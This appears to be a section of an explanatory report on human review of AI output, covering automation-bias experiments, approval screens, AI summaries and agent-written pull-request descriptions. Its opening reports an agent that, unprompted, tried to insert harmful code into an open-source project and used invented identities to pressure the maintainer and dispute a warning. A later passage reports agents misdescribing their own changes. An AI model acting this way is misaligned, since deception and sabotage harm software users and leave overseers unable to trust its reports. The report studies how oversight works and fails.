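In all of this research, the person who approves the action is also working with the agent. In a July 2026 case, the approver was an outsider. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had given agents a difficult cybersecurity task with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent, without being told to, tried to add harmful code to a public open-source project. Using several invented identities, it pressed the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

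The staff who ran the test had no approval gate for what the agent did online, so they had no chance to refuse the attempt. They learned of it only when security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. The open-source project had a gate that worked, which required a maintainer to approve changes from anyone, human or machine.

The maintainer met the conditions for independence fairly well. They hadn't proposed the change, had no stake in the agent's task, and could read the code itself instead of relying on the agent's description. Refusing also had little downside for them, since a maintainer can leave a stranger's proposal unanswered for a week and lose nothing, while a developer who refuses a command from her own agent may delay her own work.

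The maintainer also had help from a computer science student with no connection to the project. Reuters (2026) reports that the student had spotted the harmful code and posted a public warning. Two accounts run by the agent replied that he was mistaken, and he began to wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He checked his suspicions with Claude, a chatbot from the company whose model powered the agent, and stood by his warning. The maintainer then rejected the change "for security reasons".

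One refusal doesn't show how often outside approvers stop harmful code, and the test conditions were unusual. AISI warns that in several incidents it found, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. In this incident, part of that vigilance came from a student looking for an open-source project to add to his CV.

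## Do expert reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes?

Doctors, radiologists and teachers miss many of an AI system's mistakes, even when they can check its output against the case description, the mammogram or the student's work, as they could in the experiments below. The share they caught varied widely with the kind of error. Most of the experiments contained far more errors than a reviewer of a good system would see at work, so the results probably overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes.

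### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), which included how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written case descriptions, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside ordinary reference sources. Half the doctors got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. The trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained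 doctors should be able to identify them.

Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and doctors given flawed ones scored 73.3%. Under the scoring plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps, so these scores are not the percentage of patients diagnosed correctly. For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

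The average main scores differ by 11.6 percentage points, but the researchers report a difference of 14.0 (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) after using a statistical model to adjust for other influences on the scores. With only 22 doctors in each group, one group may by chance contain stronger doctors, which can make the unadjusted difference too large or too small. The adjusted estimate suggests that the errors lowered scores slightly more than the plain averages indicate.

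Both averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about twice as large, at 23 points before adjustment and 28 after. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors never saw the bad advice. The effect on those who did read it was probably larger still.

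The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, only that the course wasn't enough. It also had no group working without ChatGPT. Doctors often do better with an AI system than alone, as long as the system is usually right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with AI help. But they resisted wrong answers only 35% of the time when the AI gave a supporting citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. The second finding matters more for an approval step, because the reviewer is there to catch the system's mistakes.

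### Editing a draft without correcting it

Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a task much closer to an approval gate. In a simulation, twenty primary-care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and could edit each one before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a medicine, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

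PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested whether 20 doctors would catch the errors in four AI-generated drafts. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor caught all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only five noticed the one involving a child. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts.

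Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth of all the doctors must have edited the draft, perhaps to soften the tone or add a greeting, but left the dangerous part unchanged. An organisation that followed IMDA's advice and tracked how often reviewers change an AI system's output would count these doctors as active reviewers.

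The study was small, and each kind of error appeared in only one message. It also had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies. Some doctors might have missed the blood clot even without a draft, so the study can't show how many of the misses the drafts caused. It does show that a doctor's approval added little protection under these conditions.

In daily work, professionals don't accept everything an AI system drafts for them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. But people can reject a draft because it is too long or sounds wrong, and the figure doesn't measure how many errors remained in the drafts they used.

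### Would a colleague's mistake have fooled them too?

Qazi's trial had no group that received the same errors from a human, so it can't show whether bad information from any source would have the same effect. A doctor who gets a wrong diagnosis from a trusted consultant may also stop looking for a better one.

An experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers did make that comparison. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed each teacher a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had marked it and others that an AI system had. Each exercise had five answers, and a list stated which were correct. In the harsh version, four were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

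In the harsh version, teachers who thought a colleague had marked the work ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought an AI system had marked it. After adjustment, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.39-point gap. In the lenient version, the gaps were 1.93 points for teachers who thought a colleague had marked the work and 1.81 for those who thought an AI system had, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

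The objection largely holds, at least for this task. The AI label made teachers somewhat more willing to leave a harsh mark in place, but most of the uncorrected error was present without that label. A mark that started three points off ended about 1.4 points off, so teachers corrected only about half the error, even though the list gave them everything they needed to work out the fair mark. Some may have deliberately departed from the list, perhaps to reward effort, but that would widen the gaps under both labels and wouldn't explain the difference between them.

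In an interview for Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people see strictness in a machine as a sign of competence. The data support this only in part. A statistical analysis links much of the effect in the harsh version to how able the teachers thought the marker was, but they rated the AI system as less able than the colleague in both versions. They also gave those ratings after marking, so some may have been justifying the marks they had just given.

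The objection matters less for approval rules than for psychology. If people are just as bad at catching a colleague's errors, AI systems haven't made reviewers worse, but the reviewers still let the errors through. A company then couldn't solve the problem by replacing the agent with a person and keeping the same approval step.

### When refusing takes more work

Approval screens often make it easier to say yes than no, because a refusal needs a reason or a correction. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of that extra work in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a proposed figure. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as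 incorrect, and the other half also had to type in the right one.

Workers who had to supply the right figure reported fewer errors. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The extra work therefore made people more reluctant to object without reducing their overall accuracy.

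That is a bad trade for irreversible actions. If the operations manager wrongly refuses to delete 50 duplicate records, her company keeps them for another week, whereas a wrong approval destroys customer data. IMDA suggests that reviewers justify approvals as well as rejections, which would at least make approving take effort too.

The kind of error affected workers' accuracy far more than the extra step did. Workers caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When recognising an error required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, they caught only 31%. In one table, the proposed figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and accuracy was 21%.

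Beck and colleagues also offered half the workers a chance at a bonus for accuracy, which made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small (£0.75, for the top 10%), so a real penalty or reward might do more. Workers who had expressed sceptical views about AI in a survey a week earlier did better than enthusiasts. Goulas and colleagues similarly found the clearest deference to harsh AI marks among younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers, though some of these differences were uncertain. Both findings are correlational, but they suggest that the colleague keenest on a new system may be the wrong person to check it. The workers in Beck's study weren't experts in emissions reporting, and specialists would presumably do better on errors that can only be spotted by someone who knows the rules.

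### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A reviewer who starts from the machine's answer asks whether it could be right and adjusts it if something seems wrong, while one who starts from the evidence has to work out an answer and may reach a different one.

The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggestion supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

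These radiologists could all see the mammograms and could mostly read them correctly. Experience helped, but even the best group misread more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were invented and wrong nearly a third of the time, so we can't use these results to predict how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

Early trust may not be essential to the effect. In Beck's experiment, the first three figures were either all right or all wrong, and this had no meaningful influence on how people judged the next seven. Three figures may be too few to form an impression, or people may already have views about AI that a handful of examples doesn't change.

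### Missing what rarely appears

People also miss more errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in computer images that resembled X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

If a reviewer of AI proposals missed errors at the same rates, she would miss 35 when 1,000 proposals contained 500 errors, and three when they contained 10. A more reliable agent would still leave fewer errors overall, so the prevalence effect is no reason to prefer a less reliable one. But the reviewer would catch a smaller share of the errors just as the company came to trust the agent and reviewer together more. The size of the effect may differ for AI proposals, because reading records is a different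 task from searching images.

The table shows how common errors were in the experiments above.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Share of AI answers that were wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Online workers | 4 of the 7 that counted | Caught 31% to 82%, depending on the type of error |
| Qazi and colleagues | Doctors | 3 of 6 | Scored 11.6 points lower across all six cases |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists | 12 of 40 | Right in 20% to 46% of these cases |
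| Biro and colleagues | Doctors | 4 of 18 | Caught about a third |

In the deletion example, only 0.75% of the records are wrong. We can't assume that the manager would do as well as these reviewers, even if she were as careful and as expert in her own field.

The effect also complicates the tests that Green recommends. A company that tests its reviewers on a practice set full of known errors will probably overestimate how well they catch errors in real work. To avoid this, errors have to be about as rare in the test as they are in real work. If 1% of requests contain an error, the company would need 5,000 requests to include only 50 errors.

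### Losing the skill to check

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a problem that takes longer to appear. Designers automate a task because people do it unreliably, then ask the same people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. The better the automation, the less these people practise the task, so their skill declines. Yet they need more skill than before, because the machine usually fails in unusual situations.

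If experience protects reviewers as it did in Dratsch's experiment, an organisation that stops giving people that experience will gradually lose the protection, and its first reviewers will be the best it ever has. A doctor who wrote replies to patients for 20 years can compare an AI draft with what she would have written, but her successor may have done little except approve drafts.

None of the experiments in this section lasted long enough to test whether reviewers lose their skills by relying on AI. The participants had learned their profession mostly without AI, so the results can't show how well reviewers will do after a decade of approving its output. Professionals could keep up their skills by regularly doing some cases unaided, though this uses up some of the time the automation was supposed to save.

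### What the wider research adds

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. They conclude that automation bias depends on people's professional expertise, their knowledge of AI and how hard an answer is to check, as well as on too much trust and too little attention. Like Green, they find that explaining an AI system's output often doesn't make people's decisions more accurate. The section "What happens when reviewers read an AI summary instead of the original?" covers what reviewers see in more detail.

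Romeo and Conti's review included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, so it is better evidence of what aggravates these problems than of how common they are. They think the most promising approach is to get users to check more actively, because checking harder has reduced reliance on wrong recommendations. The follow-up trial to Qazi's, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested one prompt to do this, and "Which arrangements make human review more than a formality?" compares the remedies.

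Some clinical research gives a more favourable picture. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung tissue with and without an AI system. They were right without the AI and wrong with it in only 0.6% of observations, and 0.2% met a strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. But these are shares of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right, so they can be low even if reviewers miss many of the AI's errors. If the AI was wrong in 2% of observations, the 0.2% figure would mean that pathologists adopted one in ten of its errors. If it was wrong in 0.4%, they adopted half.

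An older study that *Black Box Warning* cites is more encouraging about reviewers. When software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases. They presumably rejected the rest, which would mean they caught about 75% of the errors, but 10% of cases still led to unnecessary drug treatment. Clinicians may have done so much better here than with the drafted replies because a trained doctor can check the rhythm directly on the heart trace.

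*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists. It found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and the notes of doctors who did not, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the researchers compared the notes to look for signs of copying, and did not test whether doctors would notice a wrong assessment.

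### How people review AI-written code

Outside experiments, nobody knows exactly which AI outputs are wrong, but researchers can use records to measure how much checking takes place. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 code changes that AI agents had proposed to projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review software. They found no recorded review for 61% of the changes. Most of the rest were reviewed only by another AI system.

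That figure overstates the contrast with human work, because some projects review few changes of any kind. In projects that received both AI-written and human-written changes, 29% of the AI-written ones had no review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. Among the reviewed changes, humans alone reviewed 8% of the AI-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones. But AI-written changes more often had both human and AI reviewers, so the share with at least one human reviewer was almost the same, at 30% for AI-written changes and 31% for human-written ones.

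About 26% of human comments on AI-written code changes instructed an AI agent to do something, such as fix a failed test, compared with 2% on human-written changes. Without these and other comments addressed to automated tools, there were about 0.43 human comments per AI-written change and 0.74 per human-written one. The remaining comments include remarks such as "thanks", so not all of them involved examining the code.

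When a reviewer tells an agent to fix a failed test, the code can improve, but the test found the error, not the reviewer. We can't tell from the records how often reviewers looked for errors that the tests had missed, because a programmer may read a change carefully and accept it without writing anything. A change without a review may also never have been added to the project.

Doctors' own accounts also suggest that they check only some of what AI systems write. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom regularly used AI to write clinical documents. On average, these users said they checked 70% of the outputs line by line. Nearly two-thirds had found at least one error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the systems more reported checking less. The survey covered only one hospital, and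 the true share checked may be lower than 70% because people tend to overstate how careful they are.

### Seconds per decision: Cigna and Lavender

Two widely reported cases involve reviewers who allegedly had only seconds for each decision. In both, the organisation disputes what the review was.

In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, ProPublica (2023) reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system compared the diagnosis in each request with the test or treatment and flagged requests where Cigna didn't consider the two a match. According to former employees, doctors then signed off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

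Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was simple sorting technology, not AI, and sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. The timing matters for reversibility, because an insurer can later pay a bill it refused, but it can't undo a delay in treating a disease. But patients who didn't appeal still had to pay the refused bills.

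At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 decisions take 100 hours. No doctor can read a medical history in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors were signing decisions the software had made. Whether the system counts as AI makes little difference to the value of those signatures. The average doesn't prove that any particular denial was wrong, because the software may have applied the rules correctly.

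In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israel's military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously, said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. They said the military knew at the time that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

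The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the conditions of international law. Outsiders haven't been able to settle the dispute because the records of what officers saw, how long they took and how often they refused are secret.

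If the officers' account is accurate, the check itself was a problem, as well as the time spent on it. Confirming that a target is male can catch cases where the system has marked a woman, but no matter how long the officer looks, it can't reveal that a man has the same name as a militant or is using a phone that once belonged to one.

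## What happens when reviewers read an AI summary instead of the original?

Someone who reads only a summary can't find an error that the summary leaves out. The operations manager could study the agent's paragraph about 40,000 duplicates for an hour without learning about the 300 separate customers. So how many errors she stops depends largely on how often she opens the records and how she checks them. In experiments, tools that led people back to the source sometimes made them faster and more accurate. People given a tidier account of an agent's work missed as many errors as before, and they seemed more confident when they missed them.

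### What a summary can hide

An AI-written summary can leave something out, change the emphasis or get a fact wrong. The operations manager's summary doesn't mention the 300 separate customers. It might also describe a permanent deletion as routine maintenance, or claim that a backup exists. The manager may know that the company has no backup, and the word "routine" may make her suspicious. But nothing on the screen would prompt her to consider that two customers, such as a father and son, might share a name.

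Let *s* be the share of errors that the summary gives away to a reader who knows the business, and *d* the share of those that she catches. For the errors that the summary hides, let *o* be the chance that she opens the original and *e* the chance that she then finds the error. Her detection rate is

detection = *s*·*d* + (1−*s*)·*o*·*e*

Suppose 30% of errors are detectable from the summaries, and the manager catches 80% of those. She also opens the records for one request in ten, and there she finds half of the errors that can't be detected from the summaries. All four figures are invented. Her detection rate is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.275, or 27.5%. The table shows the effect of changes that she or the company could make.

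| Change | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| She catches every error that the summary gives away (*d* = 1) | 33.5% |
| The summary gives away twice as many errors (*s* = 0.6) | 50% |
| She always opens the records (*o* = 1) | 59% |
| She always opens them and checks more thoroughly (*o* = 1, *e* = 0.95) | 90.5% |

Reading the summary with perfect attention would raise her detection rate by only six percentage points, while always opening the records would more than double it. The formula slightly understates her performance, by 0.3 points with the original figures, because she might also notice in the records an error that she overlooked in the summary.

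The summary contains no clue about the 300 customers, so her chance of finding them is just *o*·*e*, or 5%. The value of *e* depends on the size of her random sample, as the first section showed, and on whether she recognises the mistake when she sees it.

Even the 5% may be too high. If the manager opens the records mainly when a summary looks odd, she will tend to open them for errors that are already visible in the summary. When an error is hidden, the summary usually looks fine, so *o* for those errors could be well below one in ten.

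### How often agents misdescribe their own work

When a coding agent proposes a change to a shared program, it usually writes a description for reviewers. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the description with the code for 23,247 such changes by five agents. Their software flagged 406 (1.7%) as highly inconsistent. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

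The software's test is crude because it doesn't examine what the code does. It scores whether the length of the description fits the amount of code changed, whether the agent changed the kinds of file it mentions, and whether the wording fits the type of task. When the researchers tried it on 600 changes that two of them had labelled by hand, it found 55% of the clearly misleading descriptions, and about a quarter of its alarms were false. If those rates held for all the changes, the true share of misleading descriptions would be about 2.4%, though the researchers didn't choose the 600 purely at random. The test would probably miss a fluent description of code that does something slightly different, and a reviewer would also find the mismatch hard to spot.

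Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 descriptions that they judged partly or wholly misleading:

- 45.4% claimed changes that the agent hadn't made.
- 22.0% understated the scope of the change.
- 18.8% were incomplete or generic text.

The rest fell into smaller categories, of which understatement is probably the worst for an approval step. A reviewer told falsely that an agent added a test can look for it and see that it is missing, but if the agent mentions one changed file and leaves out another, the description gives the reviewer no reason to look for the second.

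Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged changes, compared with 80.0% of the others. This could mean that reviewers notice misleading descriptions, but the flagged changes also received slightly fewer reviews and comments. More than half of them came from Copilot, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Many flagged changes may have been unfinished drafts that nobody would have accepted, whatever the description said, because the researchers advise reviewers to check that a change isn't empty and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". For OpenAI's Codex, projects accepted 62.5% of the flagged changes. Some reviewers may have read the code and found it acceptable, but others may have trusted the description.

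The low overall rate is good news for routine work. If an agent misdescribes 2.4% of 1,000 proposals, 24 descriptions are misleading, and most may do little harm. But a reviewer who relies on the descriptions can't tell which 24 are misleading. The rate also doesn't cover mistakes like the customer records deletion, which the agent described exactly as it understood it, because an accurate description of an action could still hide that the agent was wrong to take it.

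### How a summary can change the decision

A summary can also influence a decision without stating anything false. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa and colleagues (2025) gave 70 people either original reviews of consumer products or AI-written summaries of them, and asked whether they would buy the product. People who read positive summaries said yes 83.7% of the time, against 52.3% for those who read the original reviews, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*.

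That is a difference of 31 percentage points, but nobody in the test spent any money. The researchers also chose reviews with very positive or very negative conclusions, so the effect may be smaller for ordinary reviews. The test can't show that the summaries led people to worse decisions, because there is no correct answer to whether someone should buy a pair of headphones. But it does show that a summary can make people much more willing to say yes, which is a worry when they are deciding whether to approve an irreversible action.

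The researchers also measured how often summaries changed the tone of a text. An AI model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and any mismatch counted as a change. Live Science gives the rate as 26.5%. But a mismatch isn't always a distortion. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes a review by a customer who likes a tablet's apps and light weight, complains about its storage and battery, and decides to return it. The model labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. Since the customer decided to return the tablet, the negative summary was arguably fair.

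In about 10% of cases, the summaries gave too much weight to the early part of the text. A summary of an agent's activity log with the same bias might describe the harmless preparation in detail but omit a deletion at step 20 of 40.

These tests used fairly old models, including GPT-3.5-turbo (UC San Diego, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*), and newer models may change the tone less often. But even a better model has to leave things out of a summary, and the reader doesn't get to choose what is omitted.

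### Three ways to summarise an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on approval screens. It reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft prototype that browses the web and asks for approval before taking irreversible actions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

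In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and checked its work with the existing display, which lists every step with a short explanation, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed.

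Another participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser on the same screen showed only two items in the cart. Participants found the display long and repetitive, and several looked at the details only if the final answer seemed wrong, which gives little protection against an answer that is wrong but plausible.

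The second study tested three shorter designs. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A "citation" design gave a written explanation with links to screenshots. A "specification" design listed the requirements for a correct answer, ticked those the agent had met, and then listed the agent's assumptions. In every design, participants could also open the agent's full record. They judged whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were correct, and two-thirds of those answers were wrong.

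| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

Each design came with its own tasks, so the specification may have done best partly because its errors were easier to find. Adjacent rows also differ by only three answers. But participants' explanations support the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because an agent can take sensible steps and still misread a price at one of them.

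Participants went back to the full record eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Each design produced 35 judgements, so they opened the record for at most 23%, 11% and 6% of them. These figures are the closest available to a measured value of *o*, and the invented 10% is within their range. The specification may have worked better partly because it confused some people, who had to check the record to understand it.

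### Faster and more confident, but no more errors found

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best features into a new display. It kept the full record and added the list of requirements and assumptions, with each item linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

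Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The gain came entirely from correct answers, two of which participants had wrongly rejected with the old display. The new display therefore had no measurable benefit for an approval step meant to stop irreversible mistakes.

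The new display did seem to save time. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. But when they missed an error, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old one. Both differences are uncertain because the study had so few participants. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for the difference in confidence ratings only just excludes it. The study is also too small to rule out a real improvement in accuracy.

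The row of green ticks is a likely reason for the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, so it showed a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement. The person checking then saw the agent's claim twice, once in the record and once as a tick that looked like somebody had verified it. At the operations manager's company, a similar screen might show a tick beside "all records are duplicates".

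One participant said he could check whether particular facts were right, but not whether the agent had searched everywhere it should have. Others wanted to see which sources the agent had skipped and what it had failed to find. The list of assumptions partly met this need by showing, for example, that the agent had priced tickets for non-residents. But an agent can list only the assumptions it identifies, and it may equate "same name and address" with "same person" without identifying that as an assumption.

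Participants missed nearly half of the wrong answers, even though the conditions were fairly good for finding errors. They could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. They also knew that their job was to judge the answers, and they saw far more wrong ones than a user of a reliable agent would.

### Highlighting the original

Another approach is to keep people reading the original and help them navigate it. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students three legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and asked them to answer factual questions about each one and judge how strong the case was. They randomly assigned the students to have a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the text, both or neither.

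Students with highlighting alone finished about 30% faster, with no loss on any measure of quality. The summary alone changed neither speed nor quality. Students who had both were faster than those with no help, but slower than those with highlighting alone, perhaps because the summary gave them one more thing to read.

The experiment doesn't show that summaries are harmless. Students could still see the complaint on the screen, and they had to use it for questions that a one-sentence summary couldn't answer, such as which state a company's address was in. The researchers also tested only summaries that two attorneys had both judged ready for publication. Of the 100 they considered, 58 met that standard, so the experiment left out the summaries most likely to mislead someone. Two of the researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, whose tool they were testing, though a contract gave the team full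 academic freedom.

Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which two legal specialists checked AI summaries against complaints. Highlighting cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per document. It also increased their trust in the summaries, but the study didn't measure whether they caught more mistakes.

The highlighting may not help readers notice omissions. The tool shades words more darkly if they had more influence on the summary, so an important clause that the AI model overlooks will probably be both missing from the summary and unshaded. A reader who follows the shading would then compare the summary with only the passages that support it. In a parallel study, Nielsen and colleagues found that readers divided their time between the parts of a document in the same way with and without highlighting, so this may not happen much in practice. But those readers had to answer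 questions about the whole document. An approver who only wants to confirm a summary may be more tempted to read just the darkly shaded words.

### Recommendations that cite the file

The best result for AI assistance comes from court review of default judgments. A creditor can request one when someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, and it may lead to deductions from that person's wages. Court attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes to check each request. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 granted judgments and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment altogether.

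They built an assistant that checks a case file against seven legal requirements. For each requirement, it finds relevant pages and copies out quotes or tables. Software then confirms that each quotation appears in the file. After this check, an AI model writes a recommendation with links to the original pages. The model can still misread a quotation or miss a page, but the check prevents invented quotations from being used as evidence.

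In the experiment, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with a limit of 10 minutes per case. One group had the assistant and the other worked from the files alone. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement. Across all the requirements, the published rates imply that assisted students caught about 75 of 89 defects (84%), and unaided students about 67 (75%). Only about 6% of the items were defective, a much lower share than in most of the experiments on expert reviewers.

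The time limit may explain some of the gain. When it expired, the website automatically marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. The unaided students were slower, so they may have missed more defects because they ran out of time. Attorneys in a real court have less than half the time, so they could run out more often, but they could also refuse to approve a file they hadn't finished.

Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, compared with 88% for students alone and 94% for students with the assistant. The one-point difference between the assistant alone and students with the assistant is too small to be sure that adding a person helped. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly. On the debtor's address requirement, the assisted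 group caught 12 of 19 defects and the unaided group caught 13.

Worledge and colleagues compared cited recommendations to having no AI help, so they can't tell how much of the benefit came from the citations. Students might have done almost as well with uncited recommendations from the same accurate assistant. Other evidence suggests citations can do harm. In the trial of 46 physicians described in the previous section, doctors resisted wrong answers far less often when the AI gave a supporting citation. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants also accepted wrong answers because the display contained evidence for those answers.

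These results are compatible if the outcome depends on whether people open the source and whether it can settle the question. A student can check in seconds whether a date of last payment is on the cited page, but a medical article may be genuine and still not support a diagnosis for a particular patient. The customer records are an awkward case. If the agent cites two rows with the same name and address, the manager can immediately confirm that the citation is accurate, but she also needs to see the dates of birth, which the agent had no reason to quote.

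### Listing what the summary left out

Software can also search for omissions directly. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype for transcripts of sworn testimony, which average about 3,760 lines in the paper's examples. An AI model extracts facts from the transcript, along with their page and line numbers. The system then compares these facts with the summary and shows which are missing or only partly covered. A lawyer can click on a missing fact to read the testimony and decide whether it matters.

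The prototype also checks for claims that go beyond their source. In one example, a summary mentions a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The cited testimony supports the amount but doesn't say the policy was for life insurance. Someone who glanced at the citation and saw "$10 million" might easily have accepted the whole claim.

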